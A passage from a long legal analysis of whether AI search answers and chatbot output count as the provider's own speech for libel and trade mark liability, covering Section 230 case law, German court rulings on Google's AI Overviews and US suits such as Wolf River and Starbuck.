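Section 230 differs most from the older law on adoption. Nik Richie ran a gossip site, The Dirty, where he chose which user submissions to publish and added his own remarks. Users posted insulting claims about Sarah Jones, a cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals. She demanded their removal, the site refused, and a jury awarded her more than $300,000, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Siding with Sister Circuits Sixth Circuit Enforces Immunity Under Communications Decency Act*. The trial judge had let the case go to the jury on the theory that Richie had adopted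 the posts by encouraging and commenting on them.

In *Sarah Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment, et al* (2014), Judge Gibbons reversed the judgment and ordered the lower court to enter judgment for Richie and his company. The Sixth Circuit took the material contribution test from *Roommates.com*, and Techdirt (2014) quotes its conclusion that an "adoption or ratification theory" is inconsistent with that test. A service loses protection if it is responsible for what makes the content unlawful, but not merely for approving of the content afterwards.

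So wording that would defeat a newspaper's neutral reporting privilege does not by itself remove a website's protection under Section 230. That seems to help a provider whose system confirms an accusation in a confident tone. But Richie was still the provider of his own remarks, and he avoided liability for them because Jones did not claim they were defamatory. Readers of The Dirty could see where the user's post stopped and Richie's comment began, whereas a synthesized answer has no such boundary because software wrote all of it.

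Diamond Ranch Academy v. Filer (2016) comes closer to that situation. Chelsea Filer ran a website critical of a Utah residential programme for troubled teenagers, and she drew on what former residents had reported. When the programme sued her for defamation, she argued that the information was theirs. The federal trial judge disagreed, because a reader of her posts would not have thought she was quoting anyone and she had used other people's statements to write her own comments.

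Because the judge's reasoning did not depend on any distortion by Filer, a court that applied it to AI could deny a provider protection even for a faithful summary, if it was in the system's own voice. But this is one trial judge's view, and it concerned a person who had obviously written her own posts. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with a strict material contribution test, since a faithful retelling adds nothing unlawful, and it makes better sense as a decision about "creation".

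In Henderson v. Source for Public Data (2022), the plaintiffs sued a company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that regulates background reports. The company collected court records and other public records, put them into its own format and sold them to customers, including employers. The plaintiffs alleged that it removed details about criminal charges, such as how a case had ended, and replaced them with brief, misleading summaries of its own.

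The Fourth Circuit let the suit go ahead. On the inaccuracy claims, it held that if the plaintiffs had described the company's changes correctly, those changes had contributed materially to what made the reports unlawful. The company was therefore a content provider too, even though everything in the reports came from court records.

An AI answer could easily do the same. Suppose a news article reports that prosecutors charged a man with fraud and that a jury acquitted him, and the answer mentions only the charge. Everything in the answer appears in the linked article, but under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning the provider could still lose its protection for omitting the acquittal. The court accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and the case did not concern libel, but the decision is the strongest appellate authority against treating everything derived from third-party text as third-party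 information.

### The case for protecting AI answers

Jess Miers, a lawyer who writes about internet law, argued in March 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. Henderson and colleagues describe her as taking an expansive view, in which the output is protected because it derives from other people's text. That argument is stronger for a retrieval-augmented answer than for one drawn only from a chatbot's training, because the source pages are known and a reader can often open them.

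*Marshall's Locksmith* and the Yelp case give the argument some support, since in both the courts protected things that software had made from other people's data. The statute also offers some support, because its list of protected services includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Digesting a text roughly means shortening and restating it, so Congress seems to have expected that a protected service might summarize.

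There is also a serious practical argument for immunity. If a provider were liable for accurately summarizing a critical review, a company that disliked the review could threaten to sue. The provider's cheapest response would be to stop mentioning the review, an outcome that Section 230 is partly meant to prevent.

But a newspaper article also derives from what other people told the reporter, and nobody thinks that makes it their article, so derivation alone does not make a synthesized answer someone else's information. The word "digest" helps define which services can claim protection. It does not determine who created a given piece of information, so a service that digests a page badly may still have created the error.

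Conflation is the hardest case for Miers. A company that claims protection must be able to identify the "other" provider of the information, and it could name nobody for the sentence about the attorney general and Northgate.

### The case against any protection

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House of Representatives, told the Washington Post in March 2023 that it does not cover AI chatbots. In their view, the law protects companies that host and organize other people's speech, while a chatbot produces its own content.

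The phrase "in whole or in part" supports them, because a company whose system chooses every word of a sentence seems responsible for at least part of its creation. The history also supports them. Prodigy had not written the libel on its message board and could hardly have read every post. A provider whose own model writes the libel can't say that it merely failed to notice someone else's message.

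Justice Gorsuch made a similar point in 2023 during Supreme Court argument in Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that artificial intelligence now writes poetry and polemics, and that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. The Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Some scholars consider the question largely settled. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, takes it as given that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

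It is not certain that a synthesized answer counts as the provider's own statement. Courts put little weight on what legislators say about a law decades after passing it. And if writing new words always counted as creation, a provider that quoted a customer's lie, "Northgate kept my deposit", would be protected, while one that reworded it as "Northgate did not return a customer's deposit" would not. That would be odd, because the same lie would do Northgate nearly the same harm either way.

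### The graded view

Henderson and colleagues think the answer depends on where an AI system falls on a spectrum from something like a search engine to what they call a creative engine. Protection covers text that a system merely quotes, but not a false context that the system puts around the quotation. For retrieval-augmented answers, which fall in between, they expect a complicated inquiry into how much of the text came from third parties and how much the model generated by combining their material.

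They do not assume that quotation is always protected. In one of their examples, a search system was asked "What should I do during a seizure?" and answered with items from a medical page's list of things not to do. The system had left out the heading that gave the list its meaning. They argue that a court might well deny protection because the alteration causes the harm. The missing heading has the same effect as the deleted "not" discussed earlier, even though this system only copies text.

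They also warn that a link can make things worse for the provider. If the model has invented a claim, a citation beside it wrongly suggests that an authoritative source supports it.

The way a model is trained complicates the matter further. A company that pays contractors to write example answers for training looks more like it is producing its own speech, whereas ratings from ordinary users look more like third-party content. But material written for the model tends to make it safer, while users have been known to corrupt models that learn from them. A company could therefore weaken its legal defence by improving its system.

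This position fits the precedents best of the three. The judges in the cases about the ellipsis, the map pins and the court records all asked where the harmful element had come from, and they reached different answers on different facts. Henderson and colleagues write of *how much* of the text comes from a third party, but it seems necessary to ask instead who supplied the accusation that the claimant is suing over. Quantity is a poor guide. Deleting "not" changes only one word but can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an answer about Northgate could consist almost entirely of accurate phrases from the two source pages and be false only because of the company's name.

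The drawback is that the inquiry takes time. A court would have to compare the answer with the pages the model received, and only the provider may have a record of those. Internet companies value Section 230 largely because it ends weak lawsuits before anyone has to hand over records.

### Advertisements that a model wrote

In March 2026 a federal judge in California had to decide whether Section 230 covered text from a generative model. The investors suing Meta had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements that promised high returns. The scammers behind the advertisements then used groups on WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, to persuade them to buy shares in a Chinese penny stock that ended up nearly worthless. At least 86 versions of the advertisements featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America.

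The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints long passages of the ruling in Bouck v. Meta. The investors said that the scammers had used three of Meta's tools. "Flexible Format" chose an ad's images, layout and placement. "Dynamic Creative" recombined images and text. "Advantage+ Creative" used generative AI to create new text and images. Meta argued that the tools were neutral and that the scammers alone had provided the offending content.

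Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument, relying partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist. The journalist told Advantage+ Creative that he wanted an advertisement asking users whether they were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced versions of that advertisement and added lines he had not suggested, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things for the scammers without their prompting, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

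Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's systems had spread fraudulent advertisements to more people, and he held that Section 230 barred the claim. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* quotes his view that amplification amounts to "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He thus distinguished deciding who sees a text from writing it. Ranking and retrieval in an AI search tool resemble the amplification in *Suddeth*, and generating the answer resembles the writing in *Bouck*.

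In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on his blog, Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows these cases closely, suggests one reading of *Bouck*, under which Section 230 doesn't cover new material that a model outputs instead of copying its sources or its user word for word. That would remove protection from nearly every AI Overview. But Seeborg also stressed that Meta had allegedly generated some of the false statements that tricked the investors. On a narrower reading based on that point, a new sentence that only restates a customer's accusation might still be protected, but the sentence about the attorney general wouldn't be protected on either reading.

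Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case on June 11, 2026, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a federal law that bars many class actions brought under state law over false statements connected with the purchase of securities. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false advertisements. But if Meta had helped write them, the suit was about Meta's own misstatements to people who bought shares, which the act covers. In July another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits on the same ground.

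Securities law would not normally come up when a company sues over a false AI answer about itself, so the June ruling is no obstacle to Northgate. The ruling also did not withdraw what Seeborg had said about Section 230 in March, though he said it before the investors had proved anything. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the ruling does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

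### What remains undecided

A court hearing a libel suit against an AI search tool would have to choose among these readings, but only if the provider relied on Section 230. Google did not rely on it when it moved to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's chatbot suit, according to Judge Adams's July 2026 opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. That omission is weak evidence about the law, since a defendant may have tactical reasons for leading with other arguments.

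Courts have also not decided how the user's question affects the analysis. Someone who asks "Why did the attorney general sue Northgate?" has supplied the false premise, and an answer that repeats it could count as the user's information. Henderson and colleagues think the result may depend on how much of the user's text the answer copies. But *Bouck* suggests that inspiring a statement does not make a user its only creator. A user who asks neutrally whether anyone has sued Northgate has supplied no accusation.

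Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects software that only selects content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated a platform's automated recommendations as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. That is hard to reconcile with *Suddeth*. If other courts followed *Anderson*, a provider could face liability just for choosing which pages to present, even before its model wrote anything.

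Even a provider with a good defence may now have to wait longer to benefit from it. Masnick and Beadon report in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that the Ninth Circuit ruled on August 10, 2026 that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give immunity from being sued. Masnick considers this a disaster because he thinks the law's whole value lay in ending bad cases early. The same court had said in *Roommates.com* that websites need protection from "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from ultimate liability.

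Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to make clear that the statute's protection does not extend to generative AI. Henderson and colleagues observe that the need for such a bill suggests some possibility that AI would otherwise be protected, though its supporters could present it as confirming existing law. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Seeborg decided *Bouck* the following year under the definition of a content provider that Congress wrote in 1996.

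## Why did two German courts disagree about the same Google feature?

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I, held that an AI Overview was Google's own statement. Four days later a regional court in Berlin, LG Berlin II (2026), held that Google neither presents its AI answers as its own content nor adopts what they contain. The Berlin judges did not mention the Munich ruling. Both courts relied on what a reasonable user would understand, and neither cited evidence about real users.

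Rulings by regional courts do not bind other courts. Both cases were also applications for a preliminary injunction, a fast procedure in which a party only has to make its facts credible, for example with a sworn statement, rather than fully prove them.

### Autocomplete, search results and hosts

Under German law, a person whose reputation suffers can demand that the party responsible stop, even if that party was not at fault. Lawyers call this party a *Störer*, or disturber. A search engine that adopts content as its own is a direct disturber, while one that only helps users find pages is at most an indirect one.

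The Federal Court of Justice had already made Google's duties depend on notice for two older features, autocomplete in 2013 and ordinary search results in 2018. LG München I set out the Federal Court's reasons at length. In the autocomplete case, the Federal Court treated the wrong as a failure to prevent harm, which leads to liability only if prevention was possible and could reasonably be expected.

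In the case about search results, the Federal Court thought a general duty to check pages would be almost impossible for search engines to carry out and would seriously threaten a business model that the law approves and society wants.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies alongside these precedents. Article 6 protects hosts but still lets national courts order them to end an infringement. The Munich judges read this as covering injunctions like the one before them, so the Act would have given Google limited help even if Google had been a host.

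### A publisher and other firms' subscription traps

The first claimant in Munich was a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second, a related company, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond.

When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On 20 January 2026, the suggested search produced an AI Overview that began by saying yes, Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices. Six days later, the same search produced a different text, which also began with "Yes" and said there were indications of scams.

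According to the overviews, the business lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money that customers had already paid, and withheld digital content they had bought. It supposedly changed its names and web addresses often so that people could not trace it. According to one overview, it also billed people for business listings and "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that had never taken place.

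Some of these accusations came from material about other firms. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the firms the overviews linked to them.

Their lawyer complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used to send the complaint again. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews differed and warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google said a revision through machine learning had removed the original text.

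In court, Google argued that it could at most be an indirect disturber, and that the complaints had not shown an obvious violation. It said it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other firms. Google also pointed to review sites and forums where customers complained about unjustified reminders, paid subscriptions they had not received, and changes of name and web address. In Google's view, the overview was based on information from other people's pages.

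### Why the Munich judges attributed the overview to Google

The judges first considered the form of the text. The overview answered in its own words and had its own structure, with a summary, a list of features of the alleged scam, and advice on what to do, rather than just listing links or showing short extracts. None of the linked pages was organised this way. The opening "Yes" also confirmed the suspicion expressed in the search, which a list of results would not do. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the judges held Google responsible for what the AI wrote.

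The judges gave more weight to claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, namely that the publishers were connected with the dubious firms and kept switching between those names. They added that an ordinary search would hardly have listed the law firm's warning, and certainly not as the leading source for accusations against these publishers.

Google relied on the 2018 ruling about search results, but LG München I saw two differences. First, a search engine cannot easily establish whether a stranger's page is true, whereas Google can check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. Second, the court thought that people need search engines to use the internet but do not need AI Overviews, because the list of links already makes the mass of data manageable.

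The first difference is more convincing, at least for a mix-up, because a comparison would have shown that the law firm's article was about someone else. But it would not show whether a customer's complaint was true, and for such a complaint Google is in much the same position as it was in 2018. The second difference is a reason to give the feature less protection, but it has little bearing on whose statement an overview is.

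The autocomplete ruling did not help Google either. An autocomplete suggestion completes a question, while an overview evaluates pages and formulates an answer.

Google's best argument was that reasonable users can see from the links that the text summarises other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court gave three replies. The overview went beyond those pages, so it was not just a summary of them. Speakers are not usually freed from liability just because readers can check a statement, and German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines and online teasers that make sense without the article. Finally, the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links before relying on it.

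The comparison with headlines seems right for a user who reads only the answer, though it depends partly on the layout. The judges noted that the overview gave no hint that its content might be unreliable, so a prominent warning could have weakened this reply.

The judges also left open whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The 2018 ruling limits the duty for search results to obvious violations, but the judges refused to set the same limit for overviews. With that limit, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, since the source pages did not contain the statement and Google could have ignored any falsehood that was not obvious.

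For these reasons, the court classified Google as a direct disturber. It held that Google could not use the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts because it had done more than host content. Nor could Google use the notice rule for search engines.

### When the sources did contain the complaint

Customers may well have made some of the accusations on review sites, namely that the publisher did not unlock digital content or answer the telephone. For these claims, LG München I held that Google had adopted the reviews as its own by basing new, differently worded statements on them.

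This one-sentence argument goes much further than the court's reasoning about the mix-up. It would mean that the provider in the Northgate example adopted the customer's complaint about the deposit just by rewording it, even in a faithful summary. The court had earlier quoted the Federal Court's advice to be cautious about finding adoption, but it did not explain why rewording was enough despite that advice.

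The burden of proof also made the claims harder for Google to defend. Under German law, a party that makes a factual claim that seriously damages a reputation must show that the claim is true. The court did not accept reviews by unknown users as sufficient proof, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them in any way.

The judges treated some of the accusations, including the one about dubious business practices, as opinions. German law protects opinions, even harsh or badly reasoned ones, more strongly than factual claims. But the judges gave this protection less weight here because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. They saw the overview mainly as a commercial service. Google was therefore responsible for the text as its own statement but received less protection than people get for their own opinions. The court could defend this combination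 because the opinion also rested on a false connection with other firms and would have deserved little protection even if a person had written it.

### What the Munich court refused to prohibit

The court refused one of the publishers' requests, which was to stop Google from saying that they worked with a particular debt collection company. It reasoned that working with a debt collector does not in itself damage a firm's business reputation, so the publishers still had to show that the claim was false. Their sworn statement did not address it.

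They also asked the court to prohibit the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that claim. At most, a reader might have concluded this, and the court could not prohibit a reader's opinion. A court can act against an implied claim only if it is factual and the reader cannot avoid inferring it. Otherwise, a speaker would have to anticipate and reject every possible inference.

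For the rest, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court declined Google's request to limit the order to Germany. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs, and the publishers 10% each.

The refusals show how closely the judges kept to the text. A company that feels an AI answer as a whole makes it look dishonest still has to identify a sentence to challenge. The publishers could attack the false connection with the other firms more easily than the link to a debt collector, because they had sworn that the connection did not exist.

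### Perfumes that smell like other perfumes

The applicant in Berlin belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group that sells its brands through selected dealers. EU trade marks protect the names of the perfumes. The company objected to AI answers about *Duftzwillinge* ("fragrance twins", also known as dupes), which are cheaper perfumes that imitate the smell of a famous one.

The case covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, a part of Google Search where users can ask the AI questions and follow up on its answers. When a user typed "name fragrance twins for" and then one of the brands, the AI listed several suppliers of imitations and linked to their websites. In response to a more general request, it explained what fragrance twins are and gave examples. Above some of the overviews, Google also showed advertisements for the original perfumes and for imitations.

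According to LG Berlin II, the company's argument about the technology was much like the one that succeeded in Munich. The company argued that Google creates new content, controls the algorithms and shows the result prominently without distancing itself from it. It also argued that even if the content came from others, Google adopted it by building it into its search page. It added that Google benefits commercially because the answers keep users on its site and some suppliers of imitations advertise with Google. Google replied that it only summarises information from other people's websites, and that users know they are using a search engine.

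The legal question was narrower than in Munich. The company could win its trade mark claim only if Google itself had *used* the marks. Under the case law of the EU Court of Justice, use requires active conduct and control over that conduct, since only someone with control can obey an order to stop. The defendant must also use the name in its own commercial communication, meaning that outsiders would think the name belongs to the defendant's own business.

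The Berlin judges compared two of that court's decisions. In a 2010 case, Google let advertisers choose other companies' trade marks as keywords, so that their advertisements appeared when someone searched for the brand. The EU court held that Google, although paid, had only created the technical conditions for the advertisers to use the marks. The 2022 Louboutin case was about a shopping platform that sells its own goods alongside those of outside dealers. The court held that the platform may itself be using a trade mark if users could think it was selling the branded goods in its own name. Users are more likely to think so if the platform presents all offers in the same way under its own logo and stores and ships the dealers' goods.

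### Why the Berlin judges saw only search results

The Berlin court thought Google's position was much closer to the keyword case. It held that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user recognises that Google has merely created "a new search result format" in which AI summarises the results, and does not expect Google to create content. The judges inferred this from the many links, the extracts and preview images, and the position of the overview ahead of the ordinary results. In their view, Google did not have to distance itself from the text, even if the AI did not expressly refer to the source.

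They also found that Google does not steer the content. In their view, the answer depends on which information published by others fits the user's question, according to patterns the AI recognises. Nothing in the company's submissions suggested that the AI preferred the websites of Google's advertisers. The advertisements above the overview made no difference, because being paid for advertising had not made Google a user of the trade marks in the 2010 case either.

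The reasoning about steering is the weakest part of the judgment. The court itself describes the AI as calculating likely sequences of words and following the system's instructions for summarising the pages, and Google designs that system. Google may not care which imitation an answer recommends, and that seems to be what the judges had in mind, but they went further and said that the result depends *exclusively* on what third parties have published. That cannot be correct, because an AI answer can contain a claim that no third party has published.

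A second claim, under competition law, failed because one company sells perfume and the other runs a search engine, so they do not compete. Google receives no payment for the links in the AI texts and takes no part in selling the imitations, so any increase in their sales was only a side effect.

### Can both rulings be right?

The results are easy to reconcile, because the company in Berlin had to show more than Google's authorship of the answer. Suppose a magazine prints its own list of cheap perfumes that resemble famous ones. Readers will take the list to be the magazine's statement, but they will not think the magazine sells perfume. Under the Berlin court's test, the magazine would probably not be using the trade marks, even though it wrote the list. The Berlin judges could have rejected the claim against Google for the same reason, without deciding whose statement an AI answer is.

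The Berlin court held that Google does not present the texts as its own content, adopt them or visibly take responsibility for them. This is almost word for word the test that LG München I took from the Federal Court's 2018 ruling, but the Munich judges had reached the opposite result with it. A lawyer for Google can therefore cite the Berlin judgment in a defamation case, although the opponent can reply that this part of the judgment was about trade marks.

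The answers also differed in how closely they matched their sources. The perfume company wanted Google to stop naming its brands in such answers whatever the source, and did not claim that the AI had invented anything. The judges found that the AI was summarising websites that did compare the imitations with the originals. In Munich, no source connected the publishers with the dubious firms. The rulings seem to fit a single rule, under which a faithful summary remains other people's content and one that conflates its sources is Google's own. SKW Schwarz also thinks the two decisions together offer some initial guidance, despite their different approaches.

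That rule fits the facts of both cases, but neither court adopted it. The Munich judges also relied on Google's own wording and structure, which the perfume answers had too, with a definition followed by a list. Under the Munich judges' reasoning about the customer reviews, Google adopts a source's statement if it rewords it. The Berlin judges based their view on what users expect, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is faithful to its sources. Someone who sees an overview about Verlagshaus24 cannot tell from the screen that the first source is about another firm.

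This exposes a difficulty with the adoption test. The test depends on how a text appears to an outsider, but conflation concerns where the text came from, which an outsider usually can't see. A court could deal with this by first asking whether anyone else made the statement. If nobody did, there is nothing to adopt, and the statement can only belong to the company whose system produced it. What users understand would then matter only for statements that do come from a source page. The strongest part of the Munich judgment follows this order in substance, and nothing in the facts of the Berlin case conflicts with it.

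The two courts also disagreed about control. The Munich court held Google responsible for the results because it influenced the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence over the content. Each description is partly accurate, since Google designs the system but does not choose the individual sentences. The difference arises partly from the legal question, because trade mark law is concerned with who controls the use of a particular name. But a newspaper owner does not choose individual sentences either, and the articles still count as the newspaper's own rather than its sources'.

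Notice also explains some of the difference in outcome. The perfume company had sent Google a warning letter before going to court, without success, but it told the judges in three submissions that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after learning of other people's infringements. This fit its aim of banning the brand names whatever the source, but it gave up an argument that does not depend on whose statement the answer is. The Munich publishers could show that they had complained twice and that Google had not checked properly. A future applicant could lose on authorship, as the perfume company did, and still have a claim based on notice. The Berlin judges indicated that an applicant who objects to the processing of particular search results would have to identify the links and pages involved.

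### Other German rulings

In September 2026 a third regional court dealt with AI Mode and followed the Munich court. Pfitzer (2026) describes the case in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. It began when a colleague told a doctor what Google was showing about him. The doctor had been a professor and senior physician at a university hospital until the end of June. A search for his name and the word "Freistellung" (release from work duties) produced an answer that attributed information about another former professor to him. It said that his employer had suspended him, that a court had convicted him of a crime, and that he had been involved in several employment cases.

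He wrote to Google the same day, 28 August, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning on 15 September also failed. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen prohibited three versions of the text. The court adopted the Munich view that an AI search produces new statements of its own, which the operator can compare with the sources. It also stressed that Google knew the facts and had refused to act.

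The Aachen judges thought that checking would have been easy. They wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. This is doubtful as a general method, because a chatbot may also agree with a mistaken complaint. A better check would be to read the sources, which in this case were about a different man.

The regional court in Kiel had reached a similar result in February 2024, in a case without a chatbot. A business information portal used software to collect official notices about companies, and the software assigned one notice to the wrong firm. The portal then reported that this firm faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court treated the report as the portal's own statement and did not accept automation as an excuse, since the portal had deliberately chosen to automate the process.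 In the Munich and Aachen cases, too, software had attributed one party's troubles to another, and the courts held the operator responsible.

In a Hamburg case from September 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had falsely claimed that the campaigning organisation Campact received taxpayers' money. The court issued an interim order against the company behind Grok and held that the company had adopted the statement by letting it appear on Grok's account. Pfitzer calls the ruling comparable to the one in Aachen. However, Grok's post appeared under the chatbot's own name, so it looked much less like a search result than Google's text, which was surrounded by links.

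In 2025, the regional court in Frankfurt considered AI Overviews under antitrust law. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court thought AI errors could impede competition under certain conditions, which could allow companies to obtain an injunction against false texts. An association of doctors had complained about an overview of a surgical procedure, but it lost because the court did not consider the overview false when read as a whole. Antitrust law concerns how a dominant company treats other businesses, so this route avoids part of the dispute about authorship but would be of little use against a small provider.

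Together, the rulings favour the Munich court's view where the system has confused two people or firms. They give much less support to its broader position that rewording a source is enough to make the answer the provider's own statement, because no court in the other mix-up cases needed to decide that.

### The appeals

Google disagreed with the Munich ruling and planned to appeal, according to a statement that Xpert.Digital quotes. No appeal decision appears to have come out in either the Munich or the Berlin case by early December 2026.

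An appeal in the Munich case would go to the higher regional court there, and an appeal in the Berlin case would go to the Kammergericht, Berlin's equivalent. German procedural law allows no further appeal in preliminary injunction cases, so neither dispute can reach the Federal Court in its present form. One of the parties would first have to bring ordinary proceedings, which take much longer.

Even then, the Federal Court might not settle the disagreement in a single ruling, because a reputation case and a perfume case would normally go to different panels. Its sixth civil panel decided the autocomplete and search results cases, while its first civil panel handles trade marks and unfair competition.

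### The EU Court of Justice and Gemini

The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled in its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs several Hungarian news and information websites. It says Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles and made them available to the public between June 2023 and May 2024. EU law gives press publishers a right over the online use of their publications, and the Hungarian court hearing the dispute has asked whether the chatbot's replies can infringe it.

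On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed an answer, summarised in the court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In his view, the right protects the form in which a publisher expresses the news, not the facts themselves. Whether a reply reproduces an article in breach of the right therefore depends partly on whether it recognisably reuses that form, to the point where the user no longer needs the original. It also depends on whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall.

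Szpunar considers the provider responsible for the infringement if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures that counter them credibly and effectively. A provider therefore cannot escape responsibility simply because software wrote the reply or a user asked for it. Unlike both German judgments, his approach does not depend on whom users believe to be speaking.

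The proposal does not bind the EU court. It also concerns a different kind of harm, for which staying close to the source has almost the opposite effect. A reply that keeps close to an article's wording is more likely to infringe the publisher's right, whereas the Munich overview became Google's own statement largely because it departed from its sources. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, cautions that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of what AI development involves. Northgate could still argue by analogy that rewriting other people's pages is inherent in running an AI search tool. But even if the EU court follows Szpunar, its judgment will interpret rules on copyright and press publications, and a German court hearing a defamation claim would not have to apply it.

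## If the answer is the provider's own, when is the provider liable for it?

A court can find that a false answer is the provider's own statement and still award nothing for it. The German claimants sought injunctions, which did not require them to show that Google had been careless. A claimant seeking damages in an American court must prove that a third person received the statement and that the defendant was at fault, and often must also prove actual harm. No court appears to have applied all of these requirements to an AI answer at trial.

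The real dispute most like the Northgate example comes from Minnesota. In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, which sells and installs solar panels, found an AI Overview claiming that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses but never Wolf River. The company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), describes the four pages that Google cited. Two of them, the attorney general's own announcement and a local news report, concerned a real 2022 lawsuit, but neither mentioned Wolf River. A later overview dated the lawsuit to March 2024, and another listed Wolf River among the companies sued and mentioned settlements that had returned over $300,000 to consumers.

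Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026, according to Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*. No court appears to have ruled on the libel claim since then.

### Can a sentence be libellous if nobody meant it?

In *Asemic Defamation* (2024), the law professor Dan Burk argues that a language model's output cannot be defamation. Asemic writing looks like script but has no meaning. Burk thinks a model's output is similar, because the model strings likely words together with no intent to communicate, and nobody at the company has the particular sentence in mind either. Readers supply the meaning. On this view, a false answer has no speaker, so the law would have to treat it as something else, perhaps a defective product. That would not help Wolf River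 much, since product liability has traditionally covered injured people and damaged property rather than lost customers.

Eugene Volokh had already set out the opposing view in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He argued that what the program meant does not matter, because the defendant is the company. The company offers the text to the public as an answer to their questions, and it is responsible for errors in what it communicates, whatever produced them.

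Older cases mostly support Volokh. In Hulton v Jones (1910), an English newspaper printed a comic sketch about the misbehaviour of Artemus Jones, a character it said it had made up. A real barrister had that name, and he won because readers who knew him thought the sketch was about him. The newspaper's intentions did not matter. Libel law protects reputation, which is harmed by what readers understand. A defender of Burk could reply that the writer at least meant something by his words, whereas a model means nothing. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter to the barrister.

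Burk's point is stronger where liability depends on what the defendant knew or believed, because an AI answer has no human author whose beliefs a court could examine. American courts have not ruled on his broader claim. For the purposes of its motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's case in Delaware, Google assumed that AI output "can be defamatory", and Judge Adams took no position on the point.

### Somebody else has to read it

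If Northgate's owner asks an AI tool about her own company and reads a false answer, that is not publication in the legal sense, because the statement has reached only its subject. Courts presume that somebody read an article in a circulating newspaper, but an AI answer may have only one reader, and people often discover answers about themselves by typing in their own names. To prove publication, they need to know what other users saw, and the provider is likely to have the records.

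Starbuck, a conservative activist, based his suit on 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The statements included claims that he had sexually abused a minor and had shot a man in the leg. Google argued that he had not shown who received the statements, and did not argue that any of them were true.

Starbuck cited two unnamed people who had asked him about things the AI had told them, and he mentioned his children and colleagues. He also said that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not portray the AI as a habitual liar and then rely on its statement about this. The objection seems right as a matter of evidence, since a chatbot that makes up criminal records could also make up a statistic.

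On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams nevertheless refused to dismiss the case. Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed at this stage, and she held it possible that the AI tracks its users and had counted correctly. The Hoover Institution calls Delaware's rules for this stage "unusually permissive". The ruling therefore gives little guidance on what counts as good evidence of publication, and Adams noted that Starbuck may find publication hard to prove later.

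Wolf River has firmer evidence. It says that one customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of the overview, and that others mentioned the supposed lawsuit when they cancelled.

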